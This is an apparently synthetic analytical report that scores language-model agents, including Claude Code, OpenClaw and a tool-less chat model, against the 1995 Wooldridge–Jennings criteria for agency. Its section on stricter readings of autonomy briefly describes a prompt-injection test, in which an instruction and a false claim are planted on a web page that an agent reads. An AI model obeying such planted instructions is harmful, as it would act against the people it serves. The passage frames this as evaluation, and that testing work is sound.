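# Applying the 1990s criteria of agency to language-model agents

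## The 1990s criteria and the systems they are now applied to

In computer science, an agent is a program that acts on its surroundings by itself, usually on behalf of a person, whereas an ordinary program runs when called and returns a result. Researchers took up the subject in earnest in the late 1980s and soon disagreed over which programs counted as agents. *Intelligent agents* (1995), a survey article by Wooldridge and Jennings, lists four properties that many researchers still cite: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and proactiveness. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same list to agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scoring one of these agents against the list requires the exact wording of the criteria and some idea of what the program does when it runs.

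### A survey article and its worry about a word

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote for AI researchers and for the growing number of people in mainstream computer science who had begun to talk about agents. There was plenty of excitement about the field, and they repeat a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. But the field lacked a definition of an agent. They cite a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of AI.

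Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the lack of an agreed definition of "agent" was a disaster. In *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, they wrote that if people are building useful applications, it hardly matters that they disagree about terms. But they feared that without some discussion "agent" would become a "noise" term, abused and misused until it confused researchers. Wooldridge's later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, gave "user friendly" as an example of a term this had happened to.

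The definitions fill little more than a page of a 38-page article and include no thresholds or procedure for deciding whether a program has a given property. The authors wanted to settle the vocabulary before moving on to their main subjects, which were agent theories, architectures and programming languages. People now use the list to score systems, which is a more demanding use than it was written for.

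A scenario near the start of Wooldridge and Jennings's article shows most clearly what they hoped agents would do. You are editing a file when your digital assistant interrupts to tell you that an email has arrived about a paper you sent to an important conference. It has correctly predicted that you would want to see the email at once. The paper has been accepted, and "without prompting" the assistant starts to look into travel, consults several databases, and soon shows you the cheapest and most convenient options. Wooldridge and Jennings did not claim that such systems would exist soon. A present-day language-model agent can search for travel options and summarise them without much difficulty once somebody asks, but the assistant in the scenario starts without being asked.

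### The weak notion of agency

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish two uses of the word "agent". The first, which they call weak and "relatively uncontentious", covers any hardware or, more usually, software system with the four properties.

**Autonomy.** An autonomous system runs "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state. The word "direct" matters because people write every program, start it and can switch it off, so some human involvement must be compatible with autonomy. The definition leaves open whether setting the task or approving a single step counts as direct intervention. In *Agent Software*, an overview from about the same time, Jennings set a weaker requirement, that agents should manage "the majority of their problem solving tasks" without intervention. This makes autonomy a matter of proportion, which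 is easier to meet but requires counting tasks.

**Social ability.** An agent interacts with other agents "(and possibly humans)" through "some kind of agent-communication language". The phrase refers to work by Genesereth and Ketchpel, who had in mind an expressive language in which programs exchange messages with their peers. In the best-known formal languages of this type, such as KQML, each message states its purpose, for instance to ask or to inform. The words "some kind of" leave it unclear whether English would count, and "possibly" leaves it unclear whether talking to a human is enough. Wooldridge later dropped the language requirement but made the criterion stricter in another way. He pointed out that computers constantly exchange data, whereas social ability in his sense involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals.

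**Reactivity.** A reactive system keeps track of its environment and responds to changes "in a timely fashion". The environment can be the physical world, a user at a screen, other agents or the Internet. "Timely" doesn't mean a fixed length of time, since a one-second delay may be far too long in controlling an aircraft, while a day is fine for a conference trip. As a rough standard, Wooldridge ties the response to the agent's design objectives and says it should come in time to be of some use.

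**Proactiveness** requires an agent to show "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative", not just to respond. Goal-directed behaviour alone is easy to achieve because, as Wooldridge observes, any procedure in the programming language Pascal has a goal, namely the result its author wrote it to produce. The criterion therefore depends mostly on "taking the initiative", which can mean either choosing one's own steps towards a goal that somebody else set or starting work that nobody requested.

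The travel scenario supports the second reading. Jennings sorts agents into three classes. "Gopher" agents follow pre-specified rules, such as a reminder of a lecture every Monday at two. "Service performing" agents carry out a well-defined task when a user asks, such as finding a flight. "Predictive/proactive" agents volunteer information or services unasked. The 1995 travel assistant belongs in the last class, and a program that finds the same flight on request belongs in the middle one. Jennings's work already contained both the strict and the lenient reading, because it counts gophers as agents but also calls all four properties necessary conditions for being an agent. Those conditions ought to exclude gophers, since a weekly reminder takes no initiative in any demanding sense.

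Under the lenient reading, very simple systems count as agents. Wooldridge and Jennings compare a weak agent to a background process on a Unix computer. In his later chapter, Wooldridge calls a thermostat an agent, and also xbiff, a small program that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. He does not call them intelligent agents, because in this scheme an agent needs only autonomous action, while an intelligent agent also needs the other three properties. A scorer who cites "Wooldridge" should therefore check which version is meant, because the two have different requirements.

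### The strong notion, and four attributes outside both

The second use of the word is stronger and, the authors warn, more contentious. A strong agent has the four properties and is also "either conceptualised or implemented using concepts that are more usually applied to humans". Their examples are knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

The "either … or" is awkward because it covers two different cases. An agent implemented in these terms has an identifiable component in its code, such as a store of beliefs that other parts of the program read, whereas an agent conceptualised in these terms may have no such component, and people merely find it natural to describe it that way. Whether an agent qualifies in the second way depends on the describer as much as on the program, which is why Wooldridge and Jennings go on to discuss the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's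 name for predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

They also list attributes that people "sometimes" discuss in connection with agency and that belong to neither notion:

- Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network.
- Veracity is the assumption that an agent "will not knowingly communicate false information".
- Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so that each always tries to do what is asked of it.
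- Rationality, which they define "crudely", is the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and does not act to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit.

Three of the four are phrased as assumptions a theorist makes about the agents in a model, so they make poor checklist items. Benevolence is the most likely to cause confusion with language models, because their developers train them to follow instructions, but obedience does not make a system more or less of an agent on the 1995 list. Jennings left benevolence out of his own version and added adaptability, the ability to change behaviour as conditions or knowledge change.

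### What a language-model agent does when it runs

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Further training on instructions paired with suitable responses makes the model good at carrying out requests.

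A language model cannot open a file or send an email by generating text alone. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, call models passive in the sense that they give output only in response to input. Tool calls change this. A developer describes some operations to the model, such as running a command or searching the web, and the model can then output a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software reads the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, in *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness, and a language-model agent is the model and the scaffold running together in a loop.

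Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes one short job from start to finish. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a code file.

1. The scaffold assembles the first input: standing instructions, the list of tools, any earlier conversation and the user's message.
2. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs them and appends the output, which shows three failures.
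3. The model outputs a request to read the code file and the file of tests. The scaffold appends the contents of both.
4. The model outputs an edit to the code and a request to run the tests again. This time all three pass.
5. The model outputs a short report with no tool request in it. The scaffold treats the missing request as the signal to stop, and control returns to the user.

The human typed one message, and nobody wrote down the sequence of test, read, edit and test again, unlike in the Pascal procedure. But the scaffold limits how the job runs. A developer can let every tool run without approval, require a person's approval first, or block some tools altogether. A developer can also cap the number of round trips, and Anthropic notes that a cap of two would have ended this job before the edit. The same model can therefore do the same task with a lot of human intervention or almost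 none, depending on settings outside the model.

The 1995 article contains a precedent for this. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a description of the "softbot", or software robot, which acts by issuing Unix commands that move or compress files and senses its surroundings by issuing commands that list files. The coding agent above is recognisably a softbot in which a language model chooses the commands.

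The word "turn" is used in two ways. Anthropic counts each pass through the model as a turn, so the job takes four turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, so the job takes one. Bolin's sense is more useful for the criteria because a human comes back in at the end of a turn. A claim that an agent worked for forty turns without help means something quite different in each sense.

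Three more terms describe the information available to the model. The system prompt is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's input to set the model's task and manner. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. A memory file is text the scaffold keeps outside the context window and can feed back in later, so that some information lasts through a long job or beyond the end of a session.

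These arrangements affect how the criterion of "internal state" applies. According to Bolin, Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, so the provider doesn't need to keep anything between calls. When the conversation grows too long (a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls), the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The model's weights also don't change when a user tells it something. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of telling a model that Google has a new chief executive, which can shape the current session but doesn't benefit the next user. The working state of a language-model agent is therefore mostly a transcript that the model adds to and the scaffold stores and shortens. The 1995 wording assumes a program that holds its own state, and it is not obvious how to apply it when the model and its state are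 separated in this way.

### Why the old list came back

Part of the reason is that language models made general-purpose agents look possible again. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe earlier approaches as partial successes. Agents that reasoned with symbols coped badly with uncertainty and large real-world problems. Agents that reacted directly to their surroundings were quick but might lack higher-level planning, and those trained by trial and error needed long training and generalised poorly. A language model can plan in text, adjust to feedback and hold a conversation. Xi and colleagues go through the four properties one at a time, find each satisfied or within reach, and argue that a language model makes a suitable "brain" for an agent.

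Some of their evidence is relevant, such as fluent conversation for social ability. But they also count writing original stories as evidence of autonomy, though a story's originality has little to do with whether a human intervened. Under proactiveness, they cite the effect of prompting a model to think step by step, but the person who wrote the prompt took the initiative.

The four properties also describe behaviour, which is convenient because a language model's inner workings are hard to interpret. Xi and colleagues note that many AI researchers, including Alan Turing, preferred to set aside whether a machine really thinks, and that properties such as these let them do so.

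The noise problem has returned. Bădică and colleagues regard "agentic" as largely a new buzzword for an old field, and describe the definition of an agent as "undergoing an implicit renegotiation". *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), with a subtitle about whether researchers are reinventing the wheel, cites the 1995 article for its definition, but the wording it quotes, about "flexible and autonomous action", is closer to Wooldridge's later chapter than to the four properties as first published. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) complain that newcomers borrow the old terms and ignore the theory behind them. Wooldridge is one of the paper's eight authors, but the abstract of his conference keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), nevertheless credits language models with having "given new life to our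 old dream".

Papers on language-model agents now repeat the list routinely. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) defines a language-model agent as something that "typically possesses" the four properties, and *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) names the same four and adds strong reasoning. Both papers give the list in a sentence of background, which is not evidence that any particular system has the properties. A scorer who finds either sentence cited in support of a high mark should look for other evidence.

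Researchers who do apply the criteria disagree. Xi and colleagues see all four in language models, at least in some form. La Malfa and colleagues accept that the models are reactive and proactive, but deny that they have native social behaviour and say that many systems made of several language models also lack autonomy. The disagreement is partly about what the models can do and partly about wording. For social ability, Xi and colleagues work from the 1995 phrase about a communication language, which a fluent model meets easily, while La Malfa and colleagues require an agent that can reason about the goals of others, negotiate with them and win their cooperation.

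## Choosing what to score

Wording explains only part of the disagreement among researchers. Two people who agree on every word of the 1995 list can still score the same product differently, because one is scoring the language model and the other the whole installed system, or because one requires all four properties and the other accepts three. Settling both questions before scoring avoids a lot of argument.

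### The unit

A scorer can score the language model alone, the model with its scaffold, a single deployment (one installation with its permissions, schedule and the people around it) or a group of agents. This choice can change the result from fail to pass even when the model stays the same.

A Claude model fails the reactivity criterion on its own, but has a good case for passing when scored together with its scaffold. Without tools, the model cannot find out that a file has changed since it received its input. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts a scaffold around the same model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this scaffold adds a note to the conversation if a file that the model read earlier changes on disk.

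*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the loop separates an agent from a workflow or a prompt. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a system with language-model components is not necessarily an agent system.

Naming the model and the scaffold still doesn't fix the mark, because people can run the same product in very different ways. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts the uses of Claude Code into four kinds of loop:

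| Loop | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A user's prompt | The model judges the task complete, or needs more information |
| Goal-based | A user's prompt that sets a goal | The agent reaches the goal or a maximum number of turns |
| Time-based | A set interval | The user cancels it, or the work is complete |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with no human present | Each task ends when it meets its goal; the routine continues until someone turns it off |

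In the first row, Claude Code is turn-invoked and runs only when a person or another program sends a message. In the last row, it can check a channel for bug reports every hour while the team is asleep. Permissions also vary. In manual mode, the scaffold requires the user's approval for file edits and shell commands, whereas the scheduled cloud sessions that Anthropic calls routines run without approval prompts. A scorer who is strict about "direct intervention" might fail the first setup on autonomy and pass the second.

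Groups of agents cause a different problem, because scores don't carry over between a group and its members. The 1995 definition of autonomy excludes the direct intervention of "humans or others", and "others" presumably includes other agents. Bădică and colleagues describe centralised systems in which a manager agent splits up a task, hands the pieces to worker agents and combines their results. A worker that acts only when the manager calls it might fail on autonomy, even though the group as a whole works for hours without a human. The opposite can happen with social ability, since the workers exchange messages with each other but the group may never deal with anyone outside it.

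The deployment is usually the best unit to score, because its triggers and permissions determine much of the score. But the score covers only one configuration and may be wrong as soon as somebody changes a setting.

### The rule

The 1995 article defines a weak agent as a system that "enjoys the following properties", a passage that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reprints in full. Taken literally, this requires all four properties, so a single "no" disqualifies a system. The verdict then depends on whichever criterion the scorer reads most strictly. For example, a scorer who insists on negotiation as evidence of social ability may disqualify a system on that basis alone. The 2025 paper also includes a 2024 definition that requires a natural-language interface and the ability to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf. That definition doesn't mention other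 agents, so a system could easily pass it and fail the older one.

A looser rule requires most of the properties. The word "typically" in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* has this effect, but it sets no minimum, so it can't exclude anything. "Three out of four" is a usable rule, but it treats a program that lacks autonomy the same as one that lacks social ability, and most people would think lacking autonomy is more serious.

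The third option is to score by degree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and carry out actions independently. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), on the use of language models in social science, arranges systems in levels, with the turning point at the third, where a system has planning, memory and access to tools. Agents at that level typically work in relative isolation or in loosely coordinated teams. The 1995 list requires social ability of every agent, whereas in these levels it mostly appears higher up. More recent scales score several dimensions separately and give each system a profile.

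Under any of these rules, marking the properties one by one doesn't show whether a system balances them. Wooldridge thought it easy to build a system that only pursues goals or only reacts, and hard to build one that balances the two. He compared the unbalanced systems to managers who stick with a project long after it has lost its point, or who move between projects and finish none. A system could earn a "yes" for both reactivity and proactiveness and still behave like either kind of manager.

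### The time window and the evidence

Some systems are idle most of the time, so their score can depend on how long someone observes them. OpenClaw, an assistant that people reach through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, has a heartbeat, a timer in the scaffold that wakes the model at intervals without a human message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes. An observer who watches for ten minutes may see a program that does nothing until a user writes to it, but over a day could see up to 48 runs that no user requested.

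The date matters too, because developers change the defaults. In OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, the default was not to send heartbeat results to anyone, but by October it was to send alerts to the owner as a direct message. Anyone scoring initiative would want to know which version they had. In Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 onward start in a mode where the scaffold doesn't ask the user to approve each step. Earlier versions did this only for customers on certain plans.

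Documentation is good evidence of what can start or stop a system and what its defaults are. It is much weaker evidence that a system has a property, because vendors choose their own words. For example, Anthropic calls the last loop in the table "proactive", but a person wrote its prompt and set its schedule.

Logs record what happened in each run, so a scorer can use them to count how many runs began with a human message. Jennings's standard of "the majority" of tasks requires this count. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer, and OpenClaw's transcripts distinguish a heartbeat from a finished background command.

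Only a test can show what a system does in a situation that hasn't come up. Bădică and colleagues suggest giving an agent a high-level goal that it can reach only by perceiving changes, taking the initiative and interacting with others. One successful run isn't enough, because a language model's output varies from run to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. A mark based on a test should include the number of trials.

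### Why a contrast case is needed

A definition of agency can cover far more than intended. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining an agent as something that acts autonomously (without direct intervention or guidance) and rationally (maximising performance by some measure). They found this too weak because a transistor, which is little more than an electronic switch, qualifies.

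They then considered a suggestion by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham that agents are "high-level" systems, with symbolic representations and perhaps explicit logical reasoning. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things for their time without such reasoning. The remaining option was to attribute beliefs and desires to the system, but a light switch can be described that way too. So a scorer needs to check a definition against something that should fail it and something that should pass.

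Wooldridge later included the thermostat deliberately. His thermostat has two rules, which turn the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is fine. He wrote that any control system can be viewed as an agent, a class that includes fly-by-wire aircraft and the control systems of nuclear reactors. The category is reasonable, but because it includes thermostats, we learn very little from finding that a language-model system belongs to it.

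Xbiff, the Unix mail-watcher that Wooldridge also counts as an agent, is a better comparison for present-day assistants because it operates in software and does a similar job. A scorer might give OpenClaw a "yes" for reactivity because it checks its surroundings regularly and alerts its owner. Xbiff does that too, and by default it checks every 30 seconds, 60 times as often as OpenClaw's heartbeat. The scorer can accept a "yes" for both, or can name something only OpenClaw does, such as judging whether a message is worth the owner's attention. Without the comparison, a scorer could easily credit the language model with something a timer does.

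An ordinary application can serve as a case that should fail the criteria. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, describe programs such as Microsoft Word and Google Chrome as passive recipients of instructions. They write of a user clicking a button, "There is only one agent in this process: you, the user."

### Two opposed verdicts

Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Action*, review 108 papers from 2023 to 2025 and find that large language models closely match the core properties of agents. They assess the language model itself, but their leading examples, including Reflexion, Toolformer and ReAct, are systems in which the model works with tools, memory or a loop. The review therefore attributes to the model alone behaviour that it shows with this support. They also rated candidate papers partly by their focus on agentic behaviour, so the sample is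 poorly suited to finding failures. They report that single-agent systems often struggle in dynamic environments, which is hard to reconcile with fully meeting the reactivity criterion.

*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* reaches a similar conclusion about whole systems, which "are still intelligent agents" because they face the same issues of autonomy, reactivity, proactivity and social capability. But a system can face these issues without having solved them. The article also requires communication only when several agents are involved, and uses a thermostat as an example of an agent. Nearly any language-model agent would meet that standard.

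Bădică and colleagues, by contrast, find "a nuanced picture". They accept that language-model agents can be reactive, that planning suggests some proactiveness, and that fluent language is a powerful medium for social ability. They doubt that the autonomy is genuine, because the models rely on prompts and their behaviour is hard to predict. The objection about prompts is fair, but the one about prediction is less convincing, since the 1995 criterion concerns whether the system controls its actions, not whether a developer can foresee them. Their harshest judgement is that many groups of agents are really "sophisticated distributed LLM applications". La Malfa and colleagues, the main source for these doubts, are also writing about groups.

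Wooldridge and colleagues manage to hold both views in one paper. They call most recent agent frameworks simple automation packages, and give the example of a script that sends customised messages to all of somebody's LinkedIn contacts. Yet they regard AutoGPT, a program from 2023 that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and can act on the web, as proactive in just the way the field originally envisaged. (Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, and the paper presents the company's own agent platform, so its low opinion of the alternatives deserves some discount.)

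Most of this conflict disappears once the unit being scored and the scoring rule are clear. A language model with tools may well meet a lenient version of each property while many groups of such models fail a strict version of social ability. One disagreement would remain. Bădică and colleagues report the argument that developers train language models to answer a user, with little training in dealing with other agents, so the models do badly when they have to understand another agent's beliefs and intentions. This argument needs to be tested because it is a claim about what the models can do.

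### The four systems

From here on, each of the same four systems gets a mark of "no", "in part" or "yes" on each criterion. These marks are this report's own and don't come from any published scale. "In part" means that a system meets the 1995 wording only on a lenient reading, or only with certain settings. There is no total, because a total would require one of the rules above. A Claude model can run in three of the four systems, so the differences between those three should come mainly from the scaffold and the settings.

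Xbiff, the contrast case, contains no language model. According to the *xbiff* manual page, the program beeps and raises the flag on its mailbox icon when mail arrives. A mouse click lowers the flag and makes the program treat the mailbox file's current size as empty. A user starts xbiff with a command, and the manual gives no condition under which it stops by itself.

The chat model without tools is a Claude model that a developer reaches through Anthropic's API. When it receives a request, it generates one reply and stops. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that each reply includes a stop reason, such as a normal finish, a refusal or the length limit. By default the developer sends the whole conversation with each request, as Codex does, and can write some of the model's earlier replies, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A chat product that adds web search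 or a memory file is a different system and needs its own scores.

Claude Code is scored as an interactive session with default settings. The user starts it with a prompt, and it works until the model judges the task complete or needs more information. The user can press Escape at any time to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction, which the model receives once the current tool calls finish. In the default mode of recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it judges risky. If starting Claude Code on a schedule or from an event trigger would change a score, the difference is worth recording separately.

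OpenClaw runs as one always-on process, the gateway. The *Gateway runbook* gives the commands to start it, stop it and install it as a background service. On a Mac, a stopped service starts again after a reboot unless the user added an option to the stop command. While the gateway is running, the heartbeat sends the model a fixed prompt every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. The prompt instructs the model to follow a checklist if the user has stored one, and not to infer tasks from old conversations. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code and the scaffold sends no message.

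Setting the interval to zero turns off the regular timer, although some events, such as the end of a background command, can still wake the agent. OpenClaw also describes proactive behaviour as "opt-in", so a user who wants the assistant to review an inbox or a calendar must create a scheduled job. The version scored here has the heartbeat on and no such jobs.

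## Scoring autonomy

Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of autonomy has two clauses, and a system can satisfy one and fail the other. The intervention clause requires the system to operate without direct intervention, and the control clause requires it to have some control over its actions and internal state. A music box plays to the end without anybody touching it but controls nothing. An employee whose manager signs off every letter has some control but fails the intervention clause. People who disagree about whether a language-model agent is autonomous are often thinking of different clauses, so it helps to test them separately.

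### A test for each clause

Scoring the intervention clause requires a log. The scorer marks where each run starts and stops and counts what people did in between, separating approvals of a step, answers to the system's questions, corrections and interruptions because they behave differently. The result is the number of interventions per run or, under Jennings's majority standard, the share of runs with none.

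The scorer also has to decide who the "others" are. In Claude Code's default mode, a classifier can block a command the model requests. If the scorer is assessing the whole deployment, the classifier is part of the system, so blocking a command is not outside intervention. But if only the model is being assessed, the classifier is one of the "others" and can intervene at almost every step.

Testing the control clause requires an experiment. For control over actions, an evaluator can give the system the same instruction in two different situations and check whether it acts differently. An agent told to fix failing tests should open different files when different tests fail, and should leave the code alone when they all pass. The evaluator can also give it a request that it has grounds to decline. Wooldridge's textbook chapter uses this ability to distinguish agents from the objects of object-oriented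 programming. An object runs its procedure whenever another part of the program calls it, whereas an agent decides whether to carry out a request. Language models do decline some requests.

One can test control over internal state by listing where the state is kept and who can write to each place. A language-model agent seems to have little control by this test, because a developer can alter its transcript without the model being able to detect the change. But the criterion requires only "some kind of control", and an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them back an hour later has some control over what information it will have later.

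### Is a turn-invoked model just a function?

One objection is that a turn-invoked agent is only a function, since a language model does nothing between calls, and that functions are not autonomous. Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 article gives this some support. It describes a common view of an agent as a self-contained process that runs alongside other processes and holds some state of its own. Such a process continues to exist between requests.

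The 1995 definition covers how an agent operates but leaves open how it starts. Xbiff starts when a user types a command, and something outside a program always starts it, so requiring agents to start themselves would also disqualify all the software of the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings also quote Genesereth and Ketchpel, who wrote that agents are typically larger than subroutines and have "some sort of persistent control", but "can be as simple as subroutines", which run only when called.

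Accepting the reply also avoids double counting. Starting work that nobody requested is evidence of proactiveness, so a scorer who also requires it for autonomy takes off two marks for one shortcoming.

Being called doesn't count as intervention, but then any ordinary function satisfies the intervention clause, including one that computes square roots, because it runs from start to finish without anyone stepping in. The clause only separates systems when a run is long enough, or has enough consequences, that somebody might have wanted to step in. Short runs have to be judged by the control clause, which the square-root function fails because it has nothing to choose between.

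Whether a person must start each run is often a setting. Claude Code, for example, can run scheduled loops. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists comparable features in OpenAI's Codex, such as "Automations", which let an agent work through a queue while a person steps in only when something fails. Turning these features on changes how many runs a person starts, but not how much control the agent has during a run.

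Some newer definitions of autonomy are stricter, so a scorer should check which one a colleague has used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale that places a system that acts "only when invoked by a human" on the second level, below collaborators and experts. It also includes an OECD definition of autonomy as independence from human "intervention or guidance". Hardly any language-model agent in use could fully meet that definition, because system prompts and stored checklists are guidance.

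### Stricter readings

Wooldridge and Jennings cite the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi for their definition of autonomy, but his own account is much more demanding. Castelfranchi (1995) argues in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation, so a system is always autonomous from something or somebody. In slides for a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) adds that autonomy also depends on the context and the goal. Specifying all three is more useful than just answering "yes". For example, Claude Code may be autonomous from its user in choosing which file to edit, but depend on the scaffold's permission for which commands it can run.

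Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy (choosing the means to a goal) from motivational autonomy (having goals of one's own). He later called motivational autonomy "goal autonomy" and regarded it as the full form of autonomy. An agent with goal autonomy doesn't have to be selfish. It can adopt another agent's goal, even when ordered to, as long as it could refuse and has some motive of its own for agreeing. Whether any language-model agent has such motives depends on where its goals come from, which matters more for proactiveness than for autonomy.

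Usage data show that coding agents have a lot of executive autonomy and much less autonomy in deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, the number of actions per prompt rose to about 16.

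The agent makes the remaining 30% of planning decisions, which is more than a pure executor would make. This still isn't evidence of goal autonomy, since choosing an approach normally serves a goal the user has already set. The classifier is itself a model reading transcripts, and the study leaves out non-interactive use, where people presumably make fewer decisions as the work goes on.

Castelfranchi's version of the control clause is also stricter. It concerns the agent's beliefs and goals, which a "double filter" protects from outside influence. The agent checks whether new information is relevant and credible before believing it, and adopts another agent's goal only when that serves its own. Promises and threats can't change its beliefs, a principle he names after Pascal. This suggests a test that the 1995 wording doesn't. An evaluator could put a false claim and an instruction on a web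 page the agent will read, then see whether it accepts the claim or obeys the instruction. Security researchers call the planted instruction a prompt injection. An agent that obeys it has lost control of its goals in Castelfranchi's sense, however long it can run unattended.

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) uses a different standard, under which a system is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour depends on its own experience rather than on knowledge its designer built in. One of their examples is a clock whose maker knows the date of the owner's trip to Australia and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands on that day. The clock shows the right time after the trip because of its maker's knowledge, not its own experience.

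Language-model agents are hard to score by this standard. Within a run, test results and file contents determine what the agent does next, which looks like acting on experience. But the model's weights stay fixed during the run, and it is unclear whether its training text counts as its own experience or as built-in knowledge. A memory file slightly strengthens the case for autonomy, because it lets one run affect later ones. Xbiff is easy to score, since its designers fixed everything it does.

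Enactivists take living organisms as their model of agency. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a language model isn't an autonomous agent because it doesn't produce itself through its own activity or generate its own norms or goals. The paper also argues that a language model partly fails a further condition, that an agent must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A heartbeat might help with this condition, but no scaffold makes a program produce itself in the way an organism does. This may well be the right account of what separates organisms from software, but it is little use for scoring because every program fails.

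### How long Claude Code works alone

The best public data on the intervention clause come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The paper measured how long the model worked in interactive Claude Code sessions before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. It treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, which is a good reason to measure it in use.

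The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The 45-minute figure is about 60 times the median, so it doesn't represent how long Claude Code typically works alone.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed, along with better models. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

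Minutes are a poor unit for measuring autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, and the same job done in that mode would appear less autonomous although the agent took the same steps. Counting steps avoids this problem. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how organisations use AI, adds up the steps a model takes without user intervention and the hours it is actively running, with a weight on each. It then takes a logarithm so that very long runs don't dominate the score. If an hour counts as one unit and is the only input, a 20-hour run adds ln(21)/ln(2), or about 4.4, times as much as a one-hour run.

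Anthropic also found that more experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. (The newsletter Latent Space gives it as over 50%, so it is better to quote the original.) Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data compare users at different levels of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up may have been more trusting to begin with.

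Questions from the agent are harder to score. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Each answer is a human intervention, so an agent that asks good questions loses marks under the intervention clause. But the agent chose when to stop, which counts in its favour under the control clause, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself "a form of agency". Combining the two clauses into one score will reward agents that guess instead of asking.

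### What an approval is worth

Until August 2026, Claude Code's standard settings required users to approve actions as they came up. This was nominally a lot of intervention, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with the permission checks bypassed. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans ran in auto mode unless the user had set a different default. Anthropic says that in its own testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

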